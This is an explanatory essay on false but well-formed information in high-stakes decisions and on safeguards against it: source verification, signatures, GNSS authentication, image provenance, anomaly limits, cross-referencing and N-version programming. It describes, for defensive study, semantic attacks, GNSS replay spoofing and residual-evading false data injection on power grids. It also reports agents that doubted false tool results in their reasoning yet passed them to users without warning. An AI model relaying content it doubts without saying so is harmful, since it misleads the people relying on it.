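# Cross-Referencing and Human Review as Safeguards Against False Information in High-Stakes Decisions

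## Information that is correctly formed, correctly sent and false

An accurate-but-false input is information that arrives intact, in the right format and often from its usual source, but is wrong about the world. Air traffic controllers, doctors, traders and military commanders, and the software they use, have to guard against such inputs because they seldom observe the aircraft, patient, company or missile directly. Computer security covers false information that people plant, and safety engineering covers errors from broken sensors, mix-ups and old records. Both fields rely on much the same safeguards: testing a report on its own, comparing it with other information, having a person review it, and deciding beforehand what to do if doubt remains. Most of these safeguards failed within an hour on the American stock market in August 2000.

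### The Emulex hoax

On the evening of 24 August 2000 Mark Jakob, aged 23, emailed a forged press release to his former employer, Internet Wire, which distributed corporate announcements online. Using an alias and claiming to write for Emulex, a Californian maker of network equipment, he announced that its chief executive had resigned, that the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) was investigating its accounts and that it would restate a profit as a loss. A week earlier he had sold 3,000 borrowed Emulex shares at about $80 each, expecting to buy them back for less, but the price had risen to $113. That left him with a paper loss of more than $97,000, according to the SEC's *Litigation Release No. 16671* (2000).

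Internet Wire had a safeguard against this. A spokesman told reporters for CNNfn's *Emulex hoax investigated* (2000) that company policy was to call the source of a release and verify it, but he was not sure that anyone had done so this time. An Emulex vice president said that nobody had. The forgery carried Emulex's logo and a valid contact name and telephone number, so a call to that number would probably have exposed it, if the staff had waited for the California office to open. Instead, they accepted the forger's false assurance that the release had already been checked. Internet Wire's chief executive told the Associated Press that the forger had convinced the skeleton overnight staff that all the checks were done, as Sutel (2000) reported in *Internet Wire Increasing Security Following Hoax*. Ali (2000), in *Hoax is a wake-up call for investors*, adds that the forger told a night-shift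 salesperson that the material had been approved during the day.

Internet Wire published the false release about Emulex at 9:30 a.m. New York time. At 10:13 the financial news service Bloomberg ran a headline based on it. Over the next 16 minutes, 2.3 million shares changed hands and the price fell from $103.94 to $43.00, according to the SEC's *Defendant in Emulex Hoax Sentenced* (2001). Nasdaq halted trading at 10:29, after Emulex told it that the release was false, and the shares recovered to $105.75 by the end of the day. The more familiar account of a fall from $113 to $43 starts from the previous day's close. This difference probably also explains why estimates of the lost market value range from $2.2 billion to $2.54 billion.

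The security technologist Bruce Schneier wrote in *The Third Wave of Network Attacks* (Schneier on Security, 2000) that people with preprogrammed "sell" orders suffered the worst losses. Such an order tells a broker's computer to sell once the price drops to a set level. Suppose an investor had set the level at $90 and the order went through, in the rush, at $60. She would have lost about $53 a share against the previous close, while someone who did not sell that morning would have lost about $7. A Nasdaq spokesman told CNNfn that SEC rules barred the exchange from cancelling trades made before the halt, so she could not have undone the sale.

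Emulex shares really did trade at $60 that morning, and that price triggered those orders. The orders' owners had set them to respond to price alone, on the assumption that a steep fall reflects something about the company, but for those 16 minutes the fall reflected only a press release.

### What counts as accurate but false

In the term "accurate-but-false input", "accurate" means that the data the recipient holds matches what the sender sent and has the format that the recipient's system expects. Engineers have tended to give less attention to whether the data also matches the world. Schneier draws a similar distinction in *The Age of Integrity* (2025). Data has integrity in the narrow sense if nobody has tampered with it in storage or on the way, and in the broad sense only if it was also correct from the moment of collection. An accurate-but-false input has integrity only in the narrow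 sense.

Corrupted data is a different problem because it changes after it leaves its source. A checksum (a short number computed from the data, which no longer matches if the data changes) will usually reveal it. *The AI Agents of Tomorrow Need Data Integrity* (2025), another essay on Schneier's site, lists a 2023 incident in which the US Federal Aviation Administration stopped all departing flights because of a corrupted database file. It also lists the Boeing 737 MAX, whose flight-control system repeatedly pushed the nose down in response to faulty sensor data. A checksum would not have helped there, because the sensor data was wrong from the start.

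Whether a message's origin is forged is a separate question from whether its content is true. The Emulex release was both forged and false when it reached Internet Wire. Authentication, which proves who sent a message and that nobody altered it on the way, would have caught the forgery there. Bloomberg then received a genuine Internet Wire release, so authentication would have succeeded even though the content was still false.

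True data can also be misread. Lockheed Martin's software calculated the thrust of the Mars Climate Orbiter in pound-seconds, but NASA's navigation software treated the figures as newton-seconds, and in 1999 the spacecraft burned up in the Martian atmosphere. The line between misread and badly formed data is not always sharp, since a number without its unit is arguably badly formed.

Within the definition, it helps to keep apart three ways of being false, because they escape different checks.

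- A value may be fabricated, by a person or by a fault. A clerk records the delivery of 400 vaccine doses that never arrived.
- A true value may be attached to the wrong person or object. A weighbridge correctly weighs a lorry at 31 tonnes and files the result under the number plate of the lorry behind it.
- A value may once have been true. An inspector lists a bridge as open on Monday, a flood closes it on Wednesday, and on Thursday a routing program sends an ambulance across it.

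Counting the vaccines on the shelves would show that the clerk's entry is false. Weighing the first lorry again would only confirm the 31 tonnes, because the measurement was correct, so somebody has to check which lorry it belongs to. The inspector's report would pass authentication on Thursday just as it did on Monday, and only its date shows that it no longer applies. The last two errors could have happened without anyone lying.

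### From semantic attack to cognitive hacking

The name for the deliberate version of this problem, semantic attack, comes from military writing. Libicki (1995), in *What Is Information Warfare?*, an essay for the US National Defense University, distinguished it from ordinary hacking. Unlike a hacked system, which fails, a system under semantic attack keeps running and its users believe it is working properly, but "it will generate answers at variance with reality". In one of his examples, someone fools the seismic sensors at a nuclear power plant, and the plant shuts down for an earthquake that is not happening. In another, a medical server learns from doctors' case histories which drugs work, and an attacker feeds it bad histories.

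Libicki proposed making the plant's sensors "redundant by type and distribution", so that one trick could not fool them all, and dividing decisions sensibly between people and machines. He was fairly relaxed about the danger because few such systems existed in 1995. By the time they became common, he expected designers to have added digital signatures and enough human oversight to weed out data that a computer accepts but "a human eye would reject as phony". On the same page he observed that fraud in cyberspace can move faster than human oversight, but he did not reconcile the two points. The Emulex hoax five years later supports his worry more than his reassurance. People at Internet Wire handled the release before it went out, and the damage was done within 16 minutes of the headline appearing.

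Schneier took up the idea weeks after the hoax, crediting Libicki. He described three waves of attack on networks: physical attacks on machines and wires, syntactic attacks on software logic, and semantic attacks on how people assign meaning to content. He disagreed with Libicki about signatures, which he dismissed as "cryptographic magic wands". The Emulex case doesn't support that objection well, since requiring a signature from the company would have stopped Jakob, who had no way to produce one. The objection holds better for a lying insider, an honest mistake, or anyone who receives the information after the first failure.

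Between 2001 and 2003, a group at Dartmouth College turned these essays into a research programme, the Semantic Hacking Project. *Cognitive Hacking* (Cybenko, Giani and Thompson, 2003) treats the user, rather than the machine, as the target. It defines a cognitive hack as an attack that works only if people change what they believe and do. Its opening example, Emulex, fits this definition imperfectly, because the owners of preprogrammed orders, who by Schneier's account lost the most, did not change their minds that morning. "Semantic attack" is the more useful term for high-stakes systems, taken broadly to mean any deliberate attempt to make a working system reach wrong conclusions by feeding it false content, whether a person or a program draws those conclusions.

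The Dartmouth group's more durable contribution was to sort defenses against misinformation by when they work. Conventional computer security keeps intruders out before anyone posts misinformation, while the law works after someone has acted on it. Cybenko and colleagues wanted tools for the period in between, when the false report is circulating and the user has not yet acted. In the Emulex case, the false report circulated for 43 minutes before the Bloomberg headline, and some sellers acted within a few seconds of the headline.

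They also borrowed a model from gambling theory to work out which inputs an attacker would choose. A gambler spreads his money over several horses. Horse *i* wins with probability *pᵢ*, pays *oᵢ* dollars for each dollar staked, and carries a share *bᵢ* of his money. Over many races his wealth grows at the average rate

W = Σ *pᵢ* log(*bᵢoᵢ*),

which is highest when he bets in proportion to the probabilities, so that *bᵢ* = *pᵢ*. An attacker can calculate how far W moves when each input moves, and falsify whichever moves it most. Take two evenly matched horses that each pay 2. With logarithms to base 2, W is zero and the gambler has no reason to play. Misreport the odds on one horse as 4, and W appears to be 0.5, which means that his money seems set to grow by about 41 per cent a race. A defender can run the same calculation to see which inputs deserve the most checking.

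Cybenko and colleagues' countermeasures fall into two groups. When there is only one source, a user can authenticate it, track its past accuracy, compare each new value with the trend in earlier values, or question the source in a way that tolerates a limited number of lies (an "Ulam game", after the mathematician Stanislaw Ulam). When there are several, the user can pool ratings of their reliability, apply methods from distributed computing for groups in which some members send false messages, look for collusion, or analyse writing style to find one author behind many names. Cybenko and colleagues warned that comparison with earlier values can fail, because an attacker can lead a victim far from the truth in small, believable steps.

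These methods remained mostly untested in practice. Thompson and Guillory (2025), in *The history of the semantic hacking project and the lessons it teaches*, report that the project was primarily conceptual and produced a working prototype of one countermeasure. They argue that several of the methods might have exposed a 1999 fraud in which three men posted more than 500 messages under many names and drove the shares of NEI Webworld, a defunct company, from pennies to $15. That is plausible, but they made the argument already knowing who the culprits were. They also stretch the subject to disputes over the definition of words such as "genocide" and "sentient", where control of the interpretation matters more than control of the facts. Such disputes may be important, but an extra sensor or telephone call cannot settle them, and they fall outside the definition used here.

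### Whether a computer can ask for corroboration

Schneier thought semantic attacks were more serious against computers than against people because a program receives narrower input than a person making the same decision would. It cannot request the corroborating information that people instinctively rely on, and even if it could, it would often be unable to determine what counts as corroboration or how to use it. A human trader who saw Emulex's share price falling could at least wonder why and call someone to find out.

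Computers can now demand more information. AI agents, which are language models that use tools such as web search to pursue a task, can look for further evidence in the middle of a decision. *MERMAID* (2026) surveys several systems built since 2023 that break a claim into parts and search for evidence on each. *Tool Receipts, Not Zero-Knowledge Proofs* (2026) describes a routine for checking an agent's answers that fetches every web page the agent cites and, for high-stakes claims, queries independent sources. If the agent gives a share's closing price as $150 and a separate finance service gives $148.50, the routine flags the difference. The whole routine takes 200 to 500 milliseconds.

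Schneier's last step has weakened too, since a model can now propose what would corroborate a claim. But it may not use the answer well. *Agents' Overreliance on Unreliable Tools* (2026) tested agents with false results from web searches, from other AI models working under them and from code they had run. The agents frequently adopted the false content, even where they had answered correctly without the tool. Sometimes an agent questioned the result in its reasoning, then passed it to the user with no warning. Prompts to verify reduced the problem and largely preserved accuracy when the tools were right, so at least part of the failure comes from how people set agents up.

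Web search also gives adversaries a new way in which they can mislead an agent, as Raghavan and Schneier point out in *Agentic AI's OODA Loop Problem* (2025), and the faster the agent works, the less time it has to verify anything. An agent checking on Emulex at 10:20 that morning would have found the story on several respected financial sites, all repeating Jakob's release. The value of a second source depends on whether its errors are independent of the first source's.

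### Hit rate, false-alarm rate and base rate

How far to trust a source that reports an event depends on three numbers. The hit rate is how often the source reports the event when it has occurred. The false-alarm rate is how often the source reports the event when it has not occurred. The base rate is how often the event occurs, whether or not the source reports it.

*Look Before You Leap* (Althoubi, 2026) gives realistic values for the first two. Althoubi tested a program that checks the commands an AI agent is about to run and reports the invalid ones. The program caught 95.8 per cent of invalid commands and wrongly flagged 10.0 per cent of valid ones. Suppose, for illustration, that an agent issues 10,000 commands and that 1 in 100 is invalid.

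| | Command invalid | Command valid | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Program reports a fault | 96 | 990 | 1,086 |
| Program reports no fault | 4 | 8,910 | 8,914 |
| Total | 100 | 9,900 | 10,000 |

The hit rate is 96 out of 100, the false-alarm rate 990 out of 9,900, and the base rate 100 out of 10,000. Of the 1,086 fault reports, only 96 are true, or about 9 per cent. If half the commands were invalid, the same program with the same rates would be right in about 91 per cent of its fault reports. In general, with hit rate *h*, false-alarm rate *f* and base rate *b*, the share of reports that are true is

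*hb* / (*hb* + *f*(1 − *b*)).

Each of the 990 false alarms is an accurate-but-false input. It is well formed and comes from the usual source, but it is wrong, even though nothing has broken and nobody has lied. For rare events, such as a missile launch or the sudden collapse of a healthy company, a source can therefore have a very good record and still be wrong most times it raises an alarm. A deliberate attacker makes this worse, because engineers measure both rates under ordinary conditions, while an attacker chooses when the source will fail.

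### From input to action

Raghavan and Schneier describe how a report leads to consequences with a scheme that US Air Force colonel John Boyd devised for fighter pilots: observe, orient, decide, act. The decider receives a report, fits it into a picture of the situation, chooses a response and carries it out. A check is possible at each of these steps, as it was on the morning of the Emulex hoax.

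The recipient of a report can check it in isolation by asking who sent it and whether its content is plausible. Internet Wire's rule about calling the source was a check of this kind.

While assessing the situation, the decision-maker can compare the report with information obtained another way. According to Judge Milton Pollack's opinion in *Hart v. Internet Wire* (2001), Bloomberg tried once to do this by telephoning Emulex, got no answer, and then ran the story.

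A person can review a proposed decision before it takes effect. The owners of preprogrammed sell orders had given up that review to sell faster.

A rule can set a system's default action, which is what it does when checks disagree or cannot finish before it must act. Althoubi found that letting his program abstain when unsure cut its false alarms from 10.0 to 7.0 per cent with no loss of hits, but left some commands unjudged. Nasdaq also had a rule of this kind, which let it suspend trading in a single stock during extraordinary activity. Berlo and Worrell (2002), in *Emulex, Incorporated*, found no evidence that anyone tried to use it until Emulex's chief executive, who according to the release had resigned, telephoned the exchange himself.

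## Checks on a single report: its origin and its plausibility

Software can check a single report's origin and plausibility in a fraction of a second without contacting anyone, so designers usually put these checks first.

### How a digital signature works

A digital signature is one of the strongest common forms of authentication. The signer has two linked numbers, a private key that she keeps secret and a public key that anyone may have. Her software computes a hash of the message (a type of checksum that is hard to forge) and combines it with the private key to make the signature. The recipient recomputes the hash and uses the public key to test whether the signature matches.

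In a toy version of RSA, the private key is 7, the public key is 3, and both sides divide by 33 and keep the remainder. If the message's hash is 2, the signature is 2⁷ = 128, which leaves a remainder of 29. The recipient calculates 29³ = 24,389, divides by 33 and gets a remainder of 2, which matches the hash. If someone had altered the message on the way, its hash would probably no longer be 2. Real keys have hundreds of digits, so nobody can work out the private key from the public one.

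A valid digital signature ties a message to a key, and a certificate, which is a signed statement from another organisation, ties that key to a named person, company or device. The signature can be valid whether the message is true or false, so the recipient still depends on the signer's honesty and competence. Young, Vaughan and colleagues (2026) write in *Media Integrity and Authentication*, a Microsoft study, that validated provenance "is not proof that the content is true".

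Signatures are still useful. In 2000, an essay on Schneier on Security warned that someone could rewrite old articles in a newspaper's database, and its author knew of no newspaper that checked for such changes. A newspaper could detect them if it signed every article on publication. But much important information is sent unsigned, including the positions that aircraft broadcast to controllers.

### The SEC's false bitcoin post

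In January 2024, investors were waiting for the SEC to decide whether stock exchanges could list funds that hold bitcoin. At 4:11 p.m. on 9 January, an intruder used the SEC's official account on the social network X to announce that they could. The post began "Today the SEC grants approval for #Bitcoin ETFs" (exchange-traded funds), according to The Block's *Alabama man sentenced to 14 months for hacking SEC account*.

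The SEC's chair, Gary Gensler, denied the news from his own account at 4:26. His staff posted a correction on the hijacked account at 4:42, but the SEC (2024) estimated that the intruder lost access between 4:40 and 5:30. The intruder may therefore still have been able to delete the correction when it was posted. Bitcoin rose by more than $1,000 after the false post and fell by more than $2,000 after the correction, according to the Department of Justice's *Alabama Man Sentenced to 14 Months*.

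The intruders needed only the telephone number linked to the account. Eric Council, the man sentenced in the case, printed a false identity card and used it to take over the number, which let his accomplices reset the password. A second login step might have stopped them, but X had switched it off in July 2023 at the request of SEC staff, who were having trouble logging in. It stayed off until after the attack.

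A reader who checked the post's origin would have found that it came from the real SEC account, but X had authenticated only control of a telephone number. A signing key kept on the SEC's own equipment would probably have stopped Council, so the case counts against weak authentication more than against authentication in general. Readers could also have suspected the post because it appeared first on X. The SEC says that it announces its decisions on its website and uses social media only to amplify them. Judging the content would have helped less, because the false claim was highly plausible. The SEC approved the funds the next day, as Help Net Security's *SEC's X account hacked to post fake news of Bitcoin ETF approval* (2024) records.

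The SEC's website can carry false statements too, because companies file documents there. Law360's *SEC Claims Crypto Firms' Bogus Filings Fueled $130M Scam* reports that in October 2026 the SEC sued BG Wealth Sharing and DSJ Exchange over an alleged $130 million investment fraud involving bogus filings. The SEC has removed filings that the firms allegedly used to look legitimate, according to *Crypto scammers used SEC's website to lure investors* (Adejumo, 2026). An investor who checked the web address would have confirmed only that the SEC had published the documents, which the companies had written.

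### Genuine satellite signals, false position

Satellite navigation gives a clearer test, because here the authentication worked as its designers intended. A receiver calculates its position from the navigation message in each satellite's signal, which describes the satellite's orbit and clock, and from the signal's travel time, which gives the distance. Galileo, the European Union's system, authenticates the message but not the distance. This service started on 24 July 2025 (European Commission, 2025).

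Each satellite sends a short code computed from the message and a secret key, and the system broadcasts the key only later, when a forger can no longer use it. The operators make a long chain of keys in advance, computing each from the one before with a function that nobody can practically reverse. They release the keys in the opposite order. A receiver can check that a new key is genuine by running the function on it and confirming that the result is a key it already trusts, but it cannot predict the next key. A digital signature authenticates the first key released.

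In *OSNMA* (the service's abbreviation), Pirsiavash, Broumandan and Kennedy tested a prototype. Over 24 hours on a rooftop in Calgary, it confirmed genuine messages 99.87 per cent of the time and never wrongly reported a forgery. Among the tall buildings downtown, the prototype confirmed them less than 79 per cent of the time. In most of the remaining cases, the receiver had too little data to reach a verdict, so its user would need a rule for what to do when that happens.

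They also took the receiver to a jamming trial in Norway in September 2023. The receiver detected the forgery whenever the attackers made up navigation messages or authentication data. Then the attackers jammed the real signals and rebroadcast genuine ones they had picked up elsewhere. The receiver reported the messages as authentic, which they were, and calculated a false position. In the simplest form of this attack, it calculates the position of the attacker's antenna, so the information is true but attached to the wrong object.

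Rebroadcasting takes time, and a receiver with a reliable clock can detect that the signals are late. According to Pirsiavash and colleagues, the attacker therefore has to rebroadcast the signals within a few milliseconds. Much shorter delays can still cause large errors, since delaying one satellite's signal by a thousandth of a millisecond adds about 300 metres to the satellite's apparent distance.

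These three researchers work for Hexagon, which makes receivers and has a commercial interest in further protection. But the European Union's *Galileo Open Service Navigation Message Authentication (OSNMA) Service Definition Document (SDD)* (2025) supports them. It states that the service does not authenticate distance measurements or guarantee the calculated position, and it rules out safety-critical use unless certified systems supplement the service. Two later services are to authenticate the signals used for these measurements as well.

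### Labels on images

Since 2 August 2026, the EU's AI Act has required providers of AI systems that generate images, audio, video or text to mark the output in a machine-readable form. Systems already on the market had until 2 December, according to Goodwin's *Not Delayed, Not Deferred* (2026). California's equivalent law also took effect on 2 August. From January 2027 it will forbid large platforms to strip standard provenance records, and in 2028 it will extend to new cameras and phones, as Katz explains in *AI Content Must Now Carry a Label. Cameras Are Next* (2026).

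Most companies will probably comply by using a standard from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA). A camera or program that follows it attaches a signed record to each file. An editing program adds another record, including a hash of the earlier one, so that a later change to either can be detected. C2PA (2025) defines provenance as facts about the history of a piece of digital content. Those facts don't establish whether the scene in a picture was what it appears to be. Fstoppers' *What Is Truth in a Post-Photography World?* describes a signed photograph of a staged scene as "cryptographically authentic and substantively false".

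Many images reach viewers without a label even when their makers marked them. In March 2026 Indicator, a publication that investigates digital deception, posted more than 200 AI-generated images and videos on five platforms that had promised to label them. LinkedIn and Pinterest did best, each labelling 67 per cent. Instagram labelled 15 of 105 images. Results also depended on which company's tool had made the content. Three of the platforms correctly labelled everything from OpenAI, according to IPTC, which sets technical standards for news media.

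A missing label is therefore weak evidence that an image is genuine. Suppose that half the images on a platform are AI-generated and that the platform never labels a genuine one. An unlabelled image would still have a 46 per cent chance of being AI-generated at Instagram's labelling rate, and a 25 per cent chance at LinkedIn's. Viewers could use the AI companies' own detection tools, but when Indicator looked for these in August 2026, seven providers did not appear to have one. Only one of the tools it found recognised every image from its own company.

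Even when a label is present, it can mislead. Nikon revoked all its C2PA certificates after a photographer showed that its cameras would sign fraudulent images, according to Digital Camera World's *Nikon revokes all C2PA image authenticity certificates after major vulnerability exposed*. Some checking sites continued to accept the false images, heise online's *Photo news* reported, and Nikon had not restored the service by early 2026. A camera without this flaw will still correctly certify that it took a photograph, even if the photograph shows a fake image on a screen. Katz, who works for a provenance company, mentions a Sony system that records depth to detect the flat screen.

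Young and colleagues consider conventional offline cameras too insecure to provide high-confidence provenance, and want manufacturers to build protected hardware into them. Microsoft helped to found C2PA, which makes this criticism more credible. Young and colleagues also describe how a true label could discredit a real photograph. Someone makes a trivial change to it with an AI tool, the tool correctly records that AI modified the picture, and a website shows viewers only the word "AI".

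Signed records may be most useful for showing when someone took a picture. Anyone can edit the date in an ordinary image file and pass off a picture of an old disaster as current. The system that Canon (2026) launched for news organisations in May adds trusted timestamps to its records, which should make this deception much harder.

### Testing the value itself

A plausibility check tests a report's content, regardless of the sender. For example, a sensor might report the pressure in a gas pipeline once a minute. The pressure is usually about 60 bar, and genuine readings vary around that figure with a standard deviation (a measure of typical spread) of 0.5 bar.

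Fixed limits reject values outside a set range. If a pipe could never hold more than 100 bar, a reading of 140 must be wrong. Brokers' limits on order size work the same way. A rate-of-change limit compares each value with the one before, and might flag any jump of more than 2 bar in a minute. Hospital laboratories similarly compare a patient's results with earlier ones.

A statistical anomaly detector learns what is usual from past data and flags whatever is not. It can also check several values together. For example, a pressure of 61 bar is ordinary, and so is a switched-off pump, but the two may never have occurred together.

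The simplest detector sets limits at three standard deviations from the average, here 58.5 and 61.5 bar. If accurate readings follow a normal distribution, 0.27 per cent of them fall outside these limits, which at one reading a minute means about 27 false alarms a week. Any false reading inside the limits passes, whether it comes from a sensor stuck at 60.0 bar or from an attacker who made it up.

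Tightening the limits catches more false readings but also flags more correct ones. The figures in the table are for an assumed fault that adds 1.5 bar to every reading.

| Limits (standard deviations) | Accepted range (bar) | Honest readings flagged, per 10,000 | Faulty readings passed, per 100 |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 4 | 58.0–62.0 | Fewer than 1 | 84 |
| 3 | 58.5–61.5 | 27 | 50 |
| 2 | 59.0–61.0 | 455 | 16 |
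| 1 | 59.5–60.5 | 3,173 | 2 |

Suppose that 10 faulty readings arrive among 10,000 accurate ones. With limits at three standard deviations, the operator gets about 32 flags, 5 of them for real faults. With limits at two, she gets about 463 flags, 8 of them for real faults, and will probably stop checking them. She could get even more flags if the readings are not normally distributed. For an arbitrary distribution, Chebyshev's inequality guarantees only that at most one reading in nine lies three or more standard deviations from the average, which would allow up to 1,111 flags per 10,000 readings.

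None of these settings stops an attacker who knows the limits and reports 60.2. Detectors that keep updating their baseline are also vulnerable to the small, believable steps that Cybenko and colleagues warned about. If a detector compares each reading with the average of the past day, an attacker who shifts the readings by 0.1 bar a day stays within about 0.05 bar of that average, apart from the usual scatter. After 100 days, the reported pressure is 10 bar from the true value, and the detector has raised hardly any extra flags.

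The opposite mistake is to reject a true reading because it is rare. If the pipeline bursts and the pressure drops from 60 to 40 bar within a minute, the reading breaks both the statistical limits and the rate-of-change limit. A broken sensor could produce the same reading. If a burst happens once in 20 years and this kind of sensor failure once a year, only 1 in 21 such readings is real. Software that discards them all will correctly reject 20 false readings, on average, for every burst it hides.

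In the early 1980s, NASA's software flagged satellite readings of ozone over Antarctica as suspect because they were lower than scientists thought credible. The readings were correct and showed the ozone hole. An out-of-limits value is unusual enough to investigate, but that alone is a poor reason to delete it.

### Which false inputs each check catches

| Check | Fabricated value | True value attached to the wrong object | Value that is out of date |
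|---|---|---|---|
| Digital signature | If the forger lacks the key | If someone swaps the label after signing | If the signature covers the date and the recipient checks it |
| Fixed or statistical limits | If the value is unusual | If the two objects differ enough | Rarely |
| Rate-of-change limit | If the value jumps | If the mix-up causes a jump | Only with an added test for values that never change |

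A weighbridge can validly sign a false record, for example if it files a 31-tonne lorry's weight under another lorry's number plate. A check against the second lorry's maximum weight would reveal the mix-up if that maximum is 18 tonnes, but not if the two lorries are the same model. A signed date proves how old a report on a bridge is, but somebody still has to decide how old is too old, and in flood season the answer may be a few hours. A pipeline sensor stuck at 60.0 bar is easier to catch, because readings that normally vary by half a bar will hardly ever repeat 20 times in a row.

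The clerk who recorded 400 vaccine doses that never arrived would get past all these checks. The clerk's login is valid, and if most deliveries contain between 300 and 500 doses, the number is ordinary. To find out that the entry is false, someone needs information that did not come from the clerk.

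## Cross-referencing: what a second source adds and when it adds nothing

Cross-referencing, also called collateral analysis, compares a report with information about the same matter that came by another route. Suppose a clerk records a delivery of 400 vaccine doses, and the person who compiles the monthly stock report copies that entry. A pharmacist who checks the entry against the stock report will find that they match, but they would have matched whatever had happened to the delivery, so the stock report is not a real second source.

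### How much a second alarm is worth

Suppose that a chemical plant has a gas leak on one day for every 10,000 days without one. Detector A sounds on 99 per cent of the days with a leak and on 1 per cent of the days without. The earlier formula for the share of reports that are true is a form of Bayes' rule, the standard way to revise a probability in the light of new evidence. With several reports, it is easier to use odds:

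odds after the report = odds before the report × (hit rate / false-alarm rate).

The fraction on the right is the likelihood ratio, here 0.99/0.01 = 99. When A sounds, odds of 1 to 10,000 become 99 to 10,000, so the chance of a leak is about 1 per cent.

Detector B has the same two rates as A. If their errors are independent, an alarm from B multiplies the odds by 99 again. The odds become 9,801 to 10,000, or a 49.5 per cent chance. A third independent alarm would raise the chance to 99 per cent.

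Now suppose that A and B share a power supply, and that voltage dips make B repeat 20 per cent of A's false alarms. B also sounds during 1 per cent of the other 80 per cent, its usual error rate, so it sounds during 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.01 = 20.8 per cent of A's false alarms in total. Once A has sounded, the likelihood ratio for B is only 0.99/0.208, or about 4.8, and the chance of a leak when both sound is about 4.5 per cent.

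| Relation between A and B | Leak-free days on which both sound, per 10,000 | Chance of a leak when both sound |
|---|---:|---:|
| B errs independently | 1 | 49.5% |
| B repeats 20% of A's false alarms | 21 | 4.5% |
| B always does what A does | 100 | 1% |

The power supply is a common cause. An engineer who tested the detectors one at a time would measure a 1 per cent false-alarm rate for each and notice nothing wrong. Adding detectors to the same supply would hardly help. The dips set off every detector on about 20 leak-free days in 10,000, so even if 50 detectors never missed a leak and all sounded together, the chance of a leak would stay below 5 per cent. Other common causes include a satellite time signal that several surveillance systems share and an old error that two target databases both inherited.

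For measurements there is a convenient formula. If *k* sources have normally distributed errors of the same size, and each pair of errors has correlation ρ, the sources are together worth

*k* / (1 + (*k* − 1)ρ)

independent ones, as Shao, Rezaei and Kamali (2026), in *Double counting in LLM evidence fusion*, recall from earlier work on combining forecasts. With a correlation of 0.2, five sources are worth 2.8. No number of sources can be worth more than 1/ρ, which in this case is 5.

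### What sensors reveal by disagreeing

Three thermometers in the same tank read 105, 100 and 100 degrees. The best estimate from these readings is their average, 101.7. The readings differ from it by 3.3, −1.7 and −1.7, which engineers call residuals. If the thermometers normally agree to within half a degree, residuals this large reveal a fault. But if the tank is at 100 degrees and a calibration mistake makes all three thermometers read 5 degrees too high, they all read 105. Every residual is then zero, so the readings look more reliable than before even though all three are wrong.

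Sensors that measure different quantities can also check each other if the quantities are related. For example, two pipes carry 60 and 40 litres of water a second into a junction, and a third carries 100 out. Someone who changes the 60 reading to 65 upsets the balance, but if they also change the 100 to 105, the readings balance again.

The general result comes from linear estimation. Engineers write the readings as *z* = *Hx* + *e*. Here *x* lists the unknown true quantities (the two inflows), the matrix *H* describes how each reading depends on them, and *e* is ordinary measurement error. The computer chooses the estimate *x̂* that makes the residuals *r* = *z* − *Hx̂* as small as possible overall. Now add a false component *Hc* to the readings, where *c* is any change in the unknown quantities. The estimate becomes *x̂* + *c*, and the residuals become

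*r*′ = (*z* + *Hc*) − *H*(*x̂* + *c*) = *z* − *Hx̂* = *r*.

The residuals have not changed, so a test that uses only residuals gives the same result as before. At the junction, *c* is (5, 0) and *Hc* is (5, 0, 5).

Much of the work on this problem concerns electricity grids, whose control centres estimate the state of the network from many overlapping measurements. *Graph-Theoretic Framework for Unified Analysis of Observability and Data Injection Attacks* (2018) points out that an attacker can produce any false estimate this way. According to *Smart False Data Injection attacks against State Estimation in Power Grid* (2018), the attacker can pick *c* at random to cause confusion or calculate it to change one chosen value. Xiao and Weng (2026), in *Limits of Residual-Based Detection for Physically Consistent False Data Injection*, show that the limit also holds for real grids, which run on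 alternating current and have nonlinear equations. False readings that still satisfy the power-flow equations can pass for normal ones, and the attacker does not need detailed knowledge of the grid to produce them.

Securing some meters helps, but the operator has to secure enough of them. If she protects only the outflow meter at the junction, an attacker can add 5 to one inflow reading and subtract 5 from the other, and the readings still balance. There are two unknown flows, so she needs two meters she can trust. An undetectable error would then have to be zero at both, which is possible only if *c* is zero.

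If two thermometers read 105 and 100, their residuals from the average are 2.5 and −2.5. These show a fault but not which thermometer has it, because they would be the same size either way. Outside knowledge may identify the wrong reading. For example, if both thermometers are in an open pan of boiling water at sea level, 105 is wrong. Without such knowledge, a third thermometer is needed. If it also reads 100, the 105 is probably wrong, because independent thermometers seldom fail by the same amount.

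Majority voting relies on independent sources rarely being wrong together. If three independent sources are each wrong 1 per cent of the time, at least two are wrong together only 0.03 per cent of the time. If some common cause misleads all three in 0.2 per cent of cases, the majority is wrong about seven times as often.

### Programs written by different people

Voting between identical copies of a program gives no protection against its bugs, since every copy has them. In N-version programming, several people or teams therefore write programs from one specification without consulting each other, and the system uses the majority output. The theory assumed these programs would fail independently. Knight and Leveson tested that assumption in the 1980s in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*.

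Twenty-seven students at two American universities each wrote a program to decide from radar reflections whether a simple anti-missile system should launch an interceptor. Each program had to pass 200 tests to be accepted. Knight and Leveson then ran all of them on the same million random test cases and compared the results with those of a carefully checked reference program.

Six of the students' programs never failed, and the worst failed in fewer than 1 per cent of the tests. If the programs had failed independently at these rates, two or more would have failed in the same test about 126 times. That happened 1,255 times, and in two of those tests eight programs failed.

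About half of the faults involved more than one program. Four students compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves. In exact arithmetic this makes no difference, but at the program's limited precision it sometimes does. Others forgot one of the two ways three points can lie on a straight line. The shared faults that were analysed all occurred at both universities, so a common teacher cannot explain them. Knight and Leveson suspected that some parts of a problem are harder than others and lead different people to make the same mistake.

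The programmers were students, not professional engineers, and the longest program had only 1,004 lines. But the student with the most experience of real-time software also wrote a program with several of the shared faults. Supporters of N-version programming objected to the study for other reasons too, and *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* says that critics misdescribed the work. Knight and Leveson had claimed only that voting might improve reliability less than the theory predicted, not that it was useless.

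Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026), in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, repeated the experiment with AI agents in place of the students. The agents, which ran models from several competing companies, produced 48 acceptable programs in three programming languages. Two or more programs failed together in 429 of a million tests, against 115 expected. The most common fault was in finding the smallest circle that contains three points. Many programs took the circle that passes through all three, although a smaller one is enough when the points form a long, flat triangle. Agents from different companies made this mistake, and it appeared in all three languages.

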